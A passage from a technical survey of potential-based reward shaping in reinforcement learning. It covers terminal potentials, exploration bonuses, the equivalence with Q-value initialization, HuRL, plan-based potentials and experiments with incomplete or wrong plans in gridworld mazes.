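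### The potential at the end of an episode

The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) disappears only if the potential is zero in the state where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent that is one step away from two goals, in a state with potential 0. The first goal gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the returns are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second goal for any γ above about 0.1.

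To remove the distortion, Grześ sets the potential of an episode's final state to zero. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping. If we left out the shaping reward on the last step instead, the sum would end in γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁), and the same distortion could arise one step earlier.

The potential also needs to be zero when an episode ends at a time limit. Suppose DoorKey episodes last 60 steps, the potential is 2 once the door is open, and the designer sets it to zero at the goal but not at the time limit. An agent opens the door at step 10 and could reach the goal at step 20. Discounted to step 10, the goal's reward is worth 0.7 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.64. If the agent waits for the time limit instead, the final potential is worth 2 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.21. Shaping subtracts the current potential of 2 in both cases, so waiting beside the open door is now the better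 policy.

Setting both final potentials to zero restores the correct order, but the step into the goal then earns −1.3 in total, with 0.7 from the task and −2 from shaping. Running out of time also incurs the −2, without the 0.7, so reaching the goal is still better. *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning in Long-Sequence* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) scales the potentials so that none exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. For a three-step plan and a goal reward of 1, the potentials 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the final step never earns a negative total.

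### Potentials and what the agent can see

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, but a DoorKey agent observes only part of the grid. *The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) computes the potential from that partial view, adding 0.5 for carrying the key, 1 for an open door in view and 0.5 for the goal in view. If an agent with the key turns away from the open door, its potential falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and it receives a shaping reward of about −1. It regains nearly all of this when it turns back.

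Syed cautions that invariance then holds for the process the agent observes, not for the underlying grid, and that such a potential could in principle change the best policy. The potentials still cancel over a whole episode, because the formula always subtracts the number it last added. A potential that depends on something the agent can't see is a greater danger.

Suppose two corridors lead to rooms that look identical. The designer, using a full map, gives the left room a potential of 1 and the right room a potential of 0. The task pays 0.3 for going right and nothing for going left, and one more step ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the rewards are:

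- left: 0.99 on entering the room, then −1, for a total of 0
- right: 0.3 on entering the room, then 0, for a total of 0.3

Going right is still better. But a Q-learning agent without memory can't tell the two rooms apart, so it has only one set of Q-values for both. Those values add the same amount to the estimates for both corridors. The agent therefore compares 0.99 with 0.3 and goes left, however long it trains.

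The remedy is to give the agent whatever information the potential uses. An agent that receives the state of its reward machine along with its observation already has this information. More generally, Bahrpeyma states that an invariance claim requires a state or history that contains everything the potential depends on. Syed's potential uses only what the agent can see, and Syed found no sign that it distorted the final policy.

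### Potentials that depend on the action

A rule such as "toggle the door" recommends an action, so a designer may want a potential Φ(s, a) that is higher for that action. The shaping terms still cancel except for −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The cleaning robot advised to keep a human in view therefore has to add the potential back to its Q-values before choosing an action, a remedy that Wiewiora and colleagues proposed in 2003.

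A later method turned arbitrary advice into potentials that depend on the action and the time. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Behboudian and colleagues proved this method can still change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative reduces the influence of the advice to zero during training.

### Bonuses that depend on the past

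Many exploration bonuses depend on the agent's history. In their DoorKey experiments, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues gave the agent a bonus of α/n for entering a position, where n was the number of visits to that position in the current episode and α scaled the bonus. The agent can collect this bonus by wandering instead of finishing the task.

Their repair gives the bonuses as usual, then subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. Suppose the agent receives 0.5 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode. At γ = 0.99, these bonuses are worth 0.5 + 0.495 = 0.995 at the start. The last step deducts 0.995 / 0.99² ≈ 1.015, which is also worth 0.995 at the start. The agent still gets early hints, and it is slow to learn that the bonuses are cancelled because the deduction comes so late.

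The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on later actions. Suppose the designer credits a pickup with 0.5 retroactively, but only if the agent later opens the door. When the agent reaches the door, the credit belongs to an earlier step but the deduction is still to come, so opening the door only reduces its reward from then on. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that *empowerment*, a bonus for states from which the agent can influence a lot, also violates the assumption.

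*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), a method for agents that follow written instructions, uses a related repair. The agent earns a bonus, at most once per episode, for each relevant subtask, such as "go to the red ball". The method deducts the bonuses if the agent completes the whole task. An unsuccessful agent keeps them, so they must be small compared with the reward for success.

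The late deduction has a side effect. Because the last step is so costly, the agent can learn to regard states near the end of an episode as bad, even though the goal is there. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested a version that subtracts the average bonus at every step, which brings the expected deduction to about zero. They trained PPO on the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, with these results for their smallest and largest bonuses:

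| Reward | Steps to converge (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99) | Episode length | Steps to converge (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995) | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Unrepaired bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaired bonus | 2.29 million | 37.1 | did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaired, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

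With the large bonus, the agent trained on the unrepaired version took about 11 more steps per episode than the agent trained on the averaged repair. That fits the theory, since wandering still earned extra reward in the unrepaired version. But the simple repair has the same guarantee as the averaged one, and with the large bonus its agent didn't reach the goal reliably. The paper measures variation across 16 parallel processes, which doesn't show how much the results would differ between training seeds.

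### Repairs in long episodes

The deduction also grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Bonuses worth 1 at the start require a deduction of about 600 on step 640 and about 23,000 on step 1,000. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues applied the repair to a bonus for states that a neural network predicts poorly. They tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very sparse rewards, and the agent never earned any reward from the game. Deducting each bonus one step after giving it worked better, but scores were still lower than with the unrepaired bonus. Fading the bonus out by the middle of training worked well at first, but performance later dropped and never recovered.

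Their new method adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions are best. The agent keeps separate estimates of the return from the task and the return from bonuses. Suppose walking on returns 0.8 from the task and 0.1 from bonuses, while looping returns 0.5 and 0.6. Looping would have the higher total, 1.1 against 0.9, so the method cuts the bonus for looping by slightly more than 0.2. The bonus return for looping is then about 0.4, still higher than the 0.1 for walking on. A potential that depends only on the state could not produce this difference.

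The guarantee assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training settles only on policies that no small change would improve. It holds even if episodes never end or bonuses depend on later actions. Early estimates are poor, so one variant phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, that variant scored higher than the unrepaired bonus (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, since the researchers tested three variants and only this one had a statistically significant advantage.

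### The best policy and the trained policy

The invariance theorem concerns the exact returns of policies. If a trained policy falls 0.05 short of the best one under the shaped reward, it also falls 0.05 short under the original reward. But the theorem doesn't determine how large that gap will be after a million steps, or whether shaping will make it smaller.

The exact returns contain no guidance until the agent succeeds. In DoorKey, every attempt that never reaches the goal has the same total reward, −Φ(s₀), provided that the potential is zero at the time limit. An agent that fetches the key but never reaches the goal gets the same total as one that never leaves its starting square. If the agent already had perfect Q-values, shaping would not change its choices.

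Shaping influences learning because the agent's estimates are incomplete. The agent quickly learns that picking up the key earns 0.99, but takes longer to learn about the matching deductions. Until it does, it spends its time near the door with the correct key if the potential is right, but may spend it fetching the blue key if the potential is wrong. If training stops while it is still fetching the blue key, the agent has a bad policy, even though the best policy under the shaped reward is still to open the red door.

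## Why correct shaping can still slow learning

Tabular Q-learning stores a separate Q-value for every state and action. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for this algorithm, shaping with a fixed potential Φ produces the same learning as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ to the starting Q-values.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

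To see why, compare two agents. One receives shaping rewards and has the Q-values Q(s, a). The other receives only the task's own reward, but each of its Q-values starts higher by the potential of the state, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same steps. Q-learning moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of its error, which for the shaped agent is:

error = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

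For the unshaped agent it is:

error = r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

Substituting Q + Φ for Q′ in the lower formula gives the upper one. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the estimates still differ by Φ(s) after every step. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value, so two ε-greedy agents will choose their next action with the same probabilities.

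Suppose the potentials for DoorKey's three stages are 0, 1 and 2, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. The shaped agent starts with Q-values of zero and receives a reward of 0.99 for taking the key, which raises its estimate for that action to 0.099. The unshaped agent receives no reward, but taking the key leads to a state where every Q-value starts at 1. Its error is 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, so its estimate also rises to 0.099.

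Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and related methods, and advises designers who use a table of Q-values to initialize it with Φ and leave the reward unchanged. In this setting, shaping is itself a bias on value estimates. Shaping and biasing the estimates can differ only if the learner is of another kind, the potential changes during training, or the choice of actions depends on the size of the Q-values and not just their differences. The value rescaling of Veronese and colleagues is an example of the last case because it multiplies Q-values, so adding 1 to all of them can change which action ranks highest.

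The equivalence also means that a state potential gives every action in a state the same initial value. Once the agent holds the key, for example, walking towards the door and turning in circles both start at 1. The agent has to try both to learn which is better, whereas an exploration bias can favour the recommended action from the first visit.

Low starting values can also slow learning. Wiewiora cites Koenig and Simmons (1996), who studied tasks in which an agent must reach a goal. If Q-values start below their true values, the agent may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. If they start too high and the environment is deterministic, a polynomial number is enough, because the agent switches to an untried action whenever one turns out worse than expected. A designer who considers only how to rank the states may choose a potential that makes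 the starting values too low.

Shaping can make learning much faster or much slower than it is for an agent whose Q-values start at zero. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) concludes from the equivalence that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged, but that is true only in comparison with an agent whose Q-values start at Φ.

With neural networks, the two methods are no longer equivalent. A designer could train a network to output Φ before learning begins, but every later update also changes its outputs for states the agent hasn't visited, so the advice may be lost by the time the agent reaches them. A shaping reward supplies the correct potential on every step, but the network then has to learn the shaped values, which may be larger or less smooth than the original ones. Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open.

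### What random exploration gains

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, use a small grid to show that extra reward on the way to a goal can greatly reduce the experience an ε-greedy agent needs. The agent has 13 steps to reach the goal, which leaves no room for a detour. If it gets reward only at the goal, an agent with a poor policy may have to choose all 13 correct actions by chance, so the number of episodes it needs grows roughly as (A/ε)¹³, where A is the number of available actions.

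Suppose a breadcrumb every B steps along the path gives a small reward the first time the agent reaches it. The agent only has to find the next B actions by chance, so the exponent falls from 13 to B. With four actions and ε = 0.2, A/ε is 20, so placing breadcrumbs three steps apart reduces the exponential term from 20¹³, about 8 × 10¹⁶, to 20³, or 8,000. But if the breadcrumbs lead to the wrong corner, the agent learns to follow them there and again needs an exponential number of episodes to find the goal.

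These breadcrumbs are plain bonuses, which raise the return of any policy that collects them, but potential-based shaping leaves the differences between policies' returns unchanged. When values are stored in a table, Dann and colleagues' measure of how hard a task is for ε-greedy exploration depends on rewards only through those differences, so potential-based shaping doesn't change it. Dann and colleagues attribute the gains others have observed from such shaping to optimistic or pessimistic starting values, which fits Wiewiora's result.

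### The agent still has to look far ahead

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) make a different objection in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the potential is perfect, meaning that Φ(s) equals the highest return the agent can get from s. The agent could then act optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate shaped reward. But a standard algorithm with γ = 0.99 still estimates sums over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, which makes its estimates more uncertain.

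Their remedy, HuRL, shortens the horizon. It takes a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return from each state, and a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains the agent with a different reward and discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ · h(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the agent considers only the next step and relies on h for everything beyond it. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the new discount factor is about 0.94, and the horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 17. HuRL can raise λ during training, so that the agent relies on the heuristic early and on its own experience later.

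HuRL is closely related to potential-based shaping. If a designer kept the potential-based reward r + γh(s′) − h(s) but lowered the discount factor to λγ, the result would differ from HuRL only by another potential-based term. Cheng and colleagues prefer HuRL because it keeps values in the same range as in the original task. The shaping version can also fail with algorithms that optimise only the return from the starting state. At λ = 0, such an algorithm would learn only a good first action.

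A short horizon makes the agent depend on the heuristic. Suppose two corridors have true values of 0.9 and 0.6, and the heuristic has them the wrong way round. At λ = 0, the agent enters the worse corridor however long it trains. Cheng and colleagues' main theorem splits the shortfall of a policy π, compared with the best policy, into two parts:

shortfall = regret + bias

Let V* be the best possible value in the original task, W* the best possible value in the modified task, and W(π) the value of π in the modified task. Then:

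- regret = λ · [W* − W(π)] at the start, plus (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) · [W* − W(π)] averaged over the states that π visits
- bias = [V* − W*] at the start, plus γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) · [h − W*] averaged over the states that π moves into

Regret is the part due to imperfect learning of the modified task. It is easier to reduce with limited experience when λ is small. Bias is the part due to solving the modified task instead of the original one. It is zero if h is perfect, and also if λ = 1, since the two tasks are then the same. If h is wrong by at most e in any state, the bias is at most e · (1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this bound is about 35 times e when λ = 0.95 and about 2,550 times e when λ = 0.5.

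Adding a constant to h changes neither part, so the heuristic only has to get the differences between states right. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states in which the best policy is always to go right. They tried two heuristics, one based on the values of a random policy and the other on those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earns less from the starting state, but its values rise and fall along the chain as the true values do, and HuRL found the best policy with them at λ = 0.5. With the short-sighted policy's values, HuRL failed at λ = 0.5 and was certain to succeed only as λ approached 1.

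The HuRL experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep learning algorithm for continuous control, in simulated robot tasks with 30 seeds each. In Sparse-Reacher, a robot arm receives −1 on every step until its tip reaches a target, and the heuristic was based on the distance to the target. SAC struggled both with and without potential-based shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. In four other tasks, which had dense rewards, a neural network learned the heuristic from about 500,000 steps of older data, and all the agents started from a policy that imitated those data. HuRL again learned faster, though it gained little in one task and may have settled on a worse policy in another. Adding the same heuristic as a shaping reward made SAC perform worse than it did without shaping.

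Cheng and colleagues give two explanations for shaping's poor results. One is that shaping changes the scale of rewards and values, to which algorithms like SAC are very sensitive. The other is that HuRL's lower discount factor gives the algorithm extra information, namely that the heuristic is reliable beyond the next few steps. A further test on one task, a hopping robot, supports the second explanation. HuRL worked best with λ near 0.95 and did worse with values above 0.98. Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic gave no improvement, so the benefit required both.

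The comparison doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, and it favours HuRL. Cheng and colleagues tuned SAC on the unshaped reward and used the same settings for every method, then tuned HuRL's λ schedule separately for each task and heuristic. They didn't retune SAC for the shaped reward or adjust the size of the potential. If scale was the main problem, either change might have helped shaping.

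Veronese and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that shaping is sample-inefficient and sensitive to imperfect heuristics. The experiments partly support the efficiency claim. In the theorem, however, the bias comes from shortening the horizon. Potential-based shaping keeps the original discount factor, which corresponds to λ = 1, where the bias is zero, so the theorem doesn't show that a bad heuristic biases shaping. A bad potential can still delay a shaped agent's learning for a long time, but the theorem doesn't measure that delay.

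*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trained PPO in a simulated market game with an exact mathematical solution, using the optimal value of each state as the potential. The average shaped reward was zero for the best action and negative for every other, so each step gave the agent immediate information about how good its action was. Five agents trained with shaping and five without, in pairs that shared the same initial weights and market movements. The mean payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping, with a 95 percent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and the shaped agent did better in three of the five pairs.

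Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain. But shaping also raised the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75 percent, probably because the potential of the next state depends partly on chance market movements. These movements cancel out on average, but they can make it hard to tell from a single step whether the action was good.

### Long plans

The problems so far can affect any potential. When the potential counts steps in a plan, the length of the plan matters too, as Müller and colleagues show in their 2023 work on faulty plans. Let Φ be the number of plan steps completed. Moving from step k to step k + 1 earns:

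F = γ(k + 1) − k

The shaping reward for completing another step of the plan is positive only if k, the number of steps already completed, is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99 and 19 for γ = 0.95. The reward is zero at that threshold and negative above it. Scaling the potential doesn't help, because it multiplies the whole shaping reward by the same number.

Few hand-written plans have 99 steps, but the problem begins much earlier. After the agent reaches a subgoal, every step on which it doesn't reach the next one costs (1 − γ)Φ, and this cost grows as Φ grows. Suppose the potential has just risen from Φ₁ to Φ₂ and the agent then searches for n steps without success. Its total shaping reward, discounted to the moment it reached the subgoal, is:

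γΦ₂ − Φ₁ + (γ − 1)Φ₂ · (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) = γⁿ⁺¹Φ₂ − Φ₁

The total stays at or above zero as long as γⁿ⁺¹ is at least Φ₁/Φ₂, or:

n ≤ log(Φ₁/Φ₂) / log γ − 1

For γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Plan step reached | Reward for reaching it | Cost of each further step | Steps of search before the reward is used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 67 |
| 4 → 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 21 |
| 9 → 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
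| 19 → 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |

The reward for each new subgoal hardly falls, but the agent uses it up in fewer and fewer moves. On a 16 × 16 grid, nine moves may not be enough to cross a room. An agent that has reached step 10 of the plan several times without finding step 11 can therefore learn to treat step 10 as a bad state, even though the plan is correct.

The calculation describes an incentive but doesn't predict how long learning takes. In tabular Q-learning with starting values of zero, a new state's value stays at zero while any action there is untried, so the agent doesn't anticipate the negative rewards until it has tried every action. Later updates can then lower the values of earlier states and discourage the agent from pursuing the subgoal.

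Müller and colleagues' remedy is a potential that grows exponentially:

Φ = R · bᵏ / bᴾ

Here R is the reward for reaching the goal, P is the number of steps in the plan, and b is a number above 1. The ratio between neighbouring potentials is now always b. A new subgoal earns positive reward whenever b is greater than 1/γ, and the number of search steps is the same at every stage of the plan. With γ = 0.99, the number of search steps is 67 for b = 2 and 343 for b = 32, the value used in the paper. In a household task, agents with b at or below 1/γ never succeeded within 500,000 steps, while those with larger values succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of evaluations by the end.

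The repair makes the early rewards very small. With b = 32 and a ten-step plan, the potential after the first step is 32⁻⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the goal reward. A potential this small can still guide tabular Q-learning, the method used in these experiments, because the agent only needs one estimate to be higher than another. A neural network would be unlikely to learn such a small difference. Setting b = 2 raises the first potential to about 0.002 times the goal reward but shortens the search.

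### Size and offset

Müller and colleagues cap potentials at the goal reward, because an agent that finds the goal early in training may learn to avoid it if the last step has a negative total reward. With this cap, a designer who uses a linear potential on a long plan must spread a small total over many subgoals.

Whether a reward encourages an action also depends on what the agent expected. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the first time an agent tries an action, when all its Q-values still equal some starting value q. The update moves the estimate towards r + F + γq, so the estimate rises only if:

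r + F > (1 − γ)q

An ideal potential would meet this condition for steps that raise Φ and fail it for steps that lower Φ or leave it unchanged. If r is −1 on every step, or q is far from zero, even a sensible potential can fail to do this. Multiplying the potential by a larger number might fix the problem, but the limit set by the goal reward allows only a small increase.

They add a constant to the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ in every state except the final ones changes the reward by b on every step that doesn't end the episode. (This b is a shift in reward and has nothing to do with the base of the exponential.) The best choice is:

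b = (1 − γ)q − r

Wiewiora's equivalence helps explain the formula. With r = 0, the formula subtracts q from the potential, so a shaped agent whose values start at q behaves like an unshaped agent whose values start at Φ. With r = −1, γ = 0.95 and q = 0, the formula subtracts 20. An agent that never reached the goal would get a return of −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20, so the equivalent unshaped agent's values start at that return plus Φ, which indicates where the agent might do better.

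Even a perfect potential can fail if the Q-values start at an unsuitable level. In a 25 × 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko set Φ to the optimal value of each state, so that the best actions had a shaped reward of zero and all others a negative one. Tabular Q-learning didn't converge within 100,000 steps when its Q-values started at 1 or at −1. When they start at 1, the agent has to try every action repeatedly before its estimates fall far enough to compare. When they start at −1, almost any action looks good after one try, so the agent keeps repeating whichever it tried first. Starting at zero worked but took a long time to stabilise, and starting slightly below zero fixed this.

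They then varied the shift. In a grid where only reaching the goal gave a reward, they tested three starting values with several shifts, and the agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the combination matched their formula. DQN was also sensitive to the shift. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 per step, agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1. The formula gives a shift of about 1, which worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives +1 per step, shifts of zero or less improved on unshaped DQN, while every positive shift left performance close to zero. All these potentials rank the states in the same order, and the invariance theorem applies equally to all of them.

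The shift causes a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential must still be zero. If the designer has subtracted 20 from the potential of every other state, any final step earns close to 20 in shaping reward, even if the episode ends because time runs out. In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, some of Müller and Kudenko's agents kept returning to the square where a previous episode had timed out. The runs converged either quickly or not at all.

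An unsuitable offset may also have contributed to Cheng and colleagues' result in Sparse-Reacher. Their potential was the task reward minus 100 times the distance to the target, with γ = 0.9. At a distance of 0.2 the potential is −21, so an arm that stays still receives 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 from shaping and −1 from the task. The total is positive at any distance above 0.09. Moving closer earns more, but an agent whose estimates start near zero would at first also rate staying still as a good choice. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a shifted potential, so the size of this effect is unknown.

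Potentials that change gradually, such as a distance or a degree of truth, can also penalize small steps in the right direction. An improvement d earns a positive shaping reward only if d is greater than Φ(1 − γ)/γ, where Φ is the potential before the step. Suppose a potential rises from 0 to 1 in 200 equal steps of 0.005, with γ = 0.99. Once it passes about 0.5, every further step in the right direction has a negative shaping reward. If the potential is negative instead, small steps in the wrong direction earn a positive shaping reward. An exponential potential can avoid both errors if the designer knows the smallest change that matters.

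Potentials over the states of an automaton involve the same choices. *RECREG* (2026), a study of learning under safety rules, compared an automatically computed potential with one based on the automaton's cycles. With the study's main algorithm, the automatic potential made learning slightly unstable and led to a worse final policy, while the cycle-based potential improved stability and led to the best policy. With another algorithm, the automatic potential was much more harmful. The agent behaved as safely as possible but earned no task reward. The cycle-based potential improved both safety and reward with this algorithm.

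### When advice provably saves experience

Some theoretical results do favour shaping. Bahrpeyma describes an early one by Laud and DeJong (2003), who defined the "reward horizon" as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task, not of the whole task. In DoorKey, a reward for taking the key gives the agent its first informative reward when it picks up the key instead of at the end of the whole route.

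In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Zhai and colleagues prove a more detailed result for an algorithm that explores systematically. It is based on UCBVI, which counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and uses the counts to build a model of the environment. UCBVI also gives each action a bonus that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N tries, so rarely tried actions get a larger one. This makes the agent's value estimates optimistic, and the agent keeps trying an action until the evidence shows that another is better. Without advice, the agent may have to search every part of a maze.

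Gupta and colleagues give the algorithm a rough guess U(s) at the best return from each state. The guess can be too low, but only by a known factor β, so the true value is never above β · U(s). The algorithm uses it in two ways:

- it makes the exploration bonus proportional to U, so that unpromising states attract less exploration
- it cuts off any value estimate above β · U(s)

Suppose the agent stands at a junction where the best possible return is 0.8, and the guess for the room on the right is 0.3. With β = 1.5, that room can't be worth more than 0.45. The agent's optimistic estimate for the correct route stays at 0.8 or above, so after a few visits it stops going right and never has to search the rooms beyond. With β = 3, the limit would be 0.9, which is above 0.8, so the agent could no longer use the guess to rule out the room on the right.

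Their theorem limits the regret, which is the total return the agent loses over T episodes by not yet following the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, the main term grows as:

H · β · Uₘₐₓ · √(S · A · T)

Here H is the length of an episode, Uₘₐₓ is the largest guess, A is the number of actions, and S counts only the states that the advice doesn't rule out. If the advice rules out three-quarters of the states, the main term falls by half. Another term accounts for discovering which routes to abandon. It is large when the excluded routes are only slightly worse than the best one, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

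Simulations in small mazes matched the theory. The gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor, because good advice ruled out an entire side, but small in a single corridor with only one direction to explore. Cutting off the value estimates and scaling the bonus worked best together, and the cutoff usually contributed more. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, while very large values slowed learning, especially in mazes with only a few routes to the goal. When β was set by the algorithm during training, performance was about as good as when β was given in advance, except when β was large.

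This is consistent with Dann and colleagues' analysis, which covers potential-based rewards for an agent that explores at random. Gupta and colleagues use "shaping" to mean changing the exploration bonuses and value estimates inside a systematic explorer, and they never add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The theorem is therefore better evidence for using rules to direct exploration and limit value estimates than for adding that term to the reward.

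It also offers less protection against wrong advice. In the simulations, Gupta and colleagues made each guess by rescaling the true value within the permitted range, so the advice was imprecise but never gave a useful state a value of zero. If a mistaken rule gave zero value to the only route to the goal, no finite β would satisfy the theorem's assumption. The algorithm would cut its estimates for that route to zero and might abandon it permanently, whereas a potential built on the same mistake would still leave the best policy unchanged.

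## Experiments with incomplete and wrong rules

A potential built from a wrong rule leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent may take a long time to find that policy. The delay depends on what is wrong with the rule. In one set of experiments, agents coped well with instructions that skipped a few steps. In another, agents whose rule included one flag that didn't exist stayed below the best performance for 50,000 episodes.

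### Kinds of fault

If the designer of a DoorKey plan forgets the key and writes "open the door, then go to the goal", the potential stays at 0 until the door is open, so the agent has to find the key by chance, as it would without shaping. After that, the plan helps. A missing step can do more lasting damage if the agent can finish the task without it. In Grzes and Kudenko's maze, the agent can walk to the goal with any number of the six flags. A plan that omits one flag leads the agent to finish the episode with five flags and a high reward, and nothing indicates to the agent that it could do better.

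An extra step only wastes time if the agent can carry it out, but an impossible one can block everything after it. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, give an example in which the maze contains only flag A, while the plan also includes a flag C in room C:

- steps 0 to 2: start in hall A, go through hall B to room C
- step 3: take flag C
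- steps 4 to 6: carry flag C back through hall B and hall A to room A
- steps 7 to 9: take flag A and carry both flags through hall A to room D, where the goal is

Every state from step 3 onwards includes flag C, which does not exist, so the agent can never get past step 2. With γ = 0.99 and potentials equal to the step numbers, it receives a shaping reward of 0.99 for entering hall B and 0.98 for entering room C. When it goes back without the flag, it returns to the states of steps 1 and 0 and receives −1.01 and then −1. Picking up flag A, the only real flag, matches no state in the plan and gives no shaping reward.

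A rule that puts steps in the wrong order can be impossible to follow, or it can just slow the agent down. In DoorKey, "open the door, then fetch the key" is impossible. If the potential counts only steps completed in order, fetching the key earns no reward, and the agent gets no help with the first half of the task. In the flag maze, the agent can collect the flags in any order, but a bad order makes it walk further.

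"Fetch a key" is ambiguous if the grid contains a red key, a blue key and a red door. Both keys earn the same shaping reward, so the agent will tend to fetch the nearer one. If that is the blue key, the agent can discover the mistake only by trying the door and failing to open it. If it can't put the key down, the rest of the episode is also wasted.

Some reward functions give credit for satisfying part of a rule. For "take the red key to the red door", an agent might receive half the reward for walking to the door without the key. If the door is close to the start, the agent can easily earn this reward without making progress.

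Even a correct rule can mislead the agent if the grounding is wrong. If the detector mistakes an orange key for the red one, the reward machine moves on to "open the door", and the agent no longer gets a reward for finding the red key.

### Faulty plans in the flag maze

Grzes and Kudenko trained agents for 100,000 episodes, with ten runs per setting and ε falling steadily from 0.3 to 0.01. They tested no shaping, the potentials based on the plan, on all abstract states and on the flag count, and the sum of the plan potential and the flag count. They paired each option with two learners, SARSA and DynaQ. DynaQ also records the state and reward that followed each action, and uses this record to make simulated updates between real steps.

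DynaQ depended much less on the plan. Without shaping, it brought 5.4 flags to the goal on average, against at most one for SARSA. With a correct plan, DynaQ collected all six in every run. Grzes and Kudenko then introduced four faults:

| Fault | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|
| The maze has a passage from room E to room B that the planner didn't know about | No harm | No harm |
| The plan uses that passage, but it doesn't exist | Very harmful | Close to the best policy, and better than with no shaping or the flag count |
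| The plan leaves out flag B | No better than the plan | Better than the plan, but only with the plan potential |
| The plan collects the flags in a slow order | No better than the plan | Better than the plan, but only with the plan potential plus the flag count |

The unknown passage did no harm because the shaping reward favors shortcuts. The potential is 6 in room E once the agent has that room's flags, and 9 in room B, so an agent that discovers the passage from E to B earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 in a single step.

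When the plan includes a passage that does not exist, the only route from room E to room B goes through room C and hall B. The potential stays at 6 along this route, so the agent has to find the route without guidance.

A missing flag is hard to learn about because a sixth flag raises the reward at the goal by only a fifth. With γ = 0.99, fetching that flag is worthwhile only if the detour takes at most 18 extra steps, and a ten-step detour raises the discounted reward by just 8.5 percent. SARSA may have to make the detour many times before its estimates reflect the difference. DynaQ can find the flag once and then use simulated updates to carry the higher reward back along the route.

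Grzes and Kudenko showed a learning curve only for the unknown passage and summarised the other results in words, so the size of the damage is unknown. They concluded that plan-based shaping still performed best when plans contained errors, although it didn't always lead to the best policy. *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2013) cites the same work as showing that a flawed plan can be worse than no plan. The table partly supports both readings, since the same imaginary passage badly harmed SARSA, while DynaQ still did better than it had without shaping.

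### Why agents stayed below the best policy

Efthymiadis and colleagues used a similar maze with 100 points per flag. They trained SARSA agents for 50,000 episodes, ten times for each faulty plan. In the 2013 experiments, some plans contained flags that didn't exist and others left out real ones. In the 2016 paper, they tested only non-existent flags, mainly one to three, and reported similar results with up to eight. With both types of fault, agents that kept the original plan performed below the best level throughout. In the 2016 experiments, these agents' behaviour didn't change significantly after the first 5,000 episodes.

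This doesn't contradict the invariance theorem, because the best policy was still to collect all the real flags. The agents didn't find that policy in the time they had. Proofs that a learner will eventually find the best policy assume that it keeps trying every action in every state. In practice, an agent may try some sequences of actions so rarely that 50,000 episodes aren't enough.

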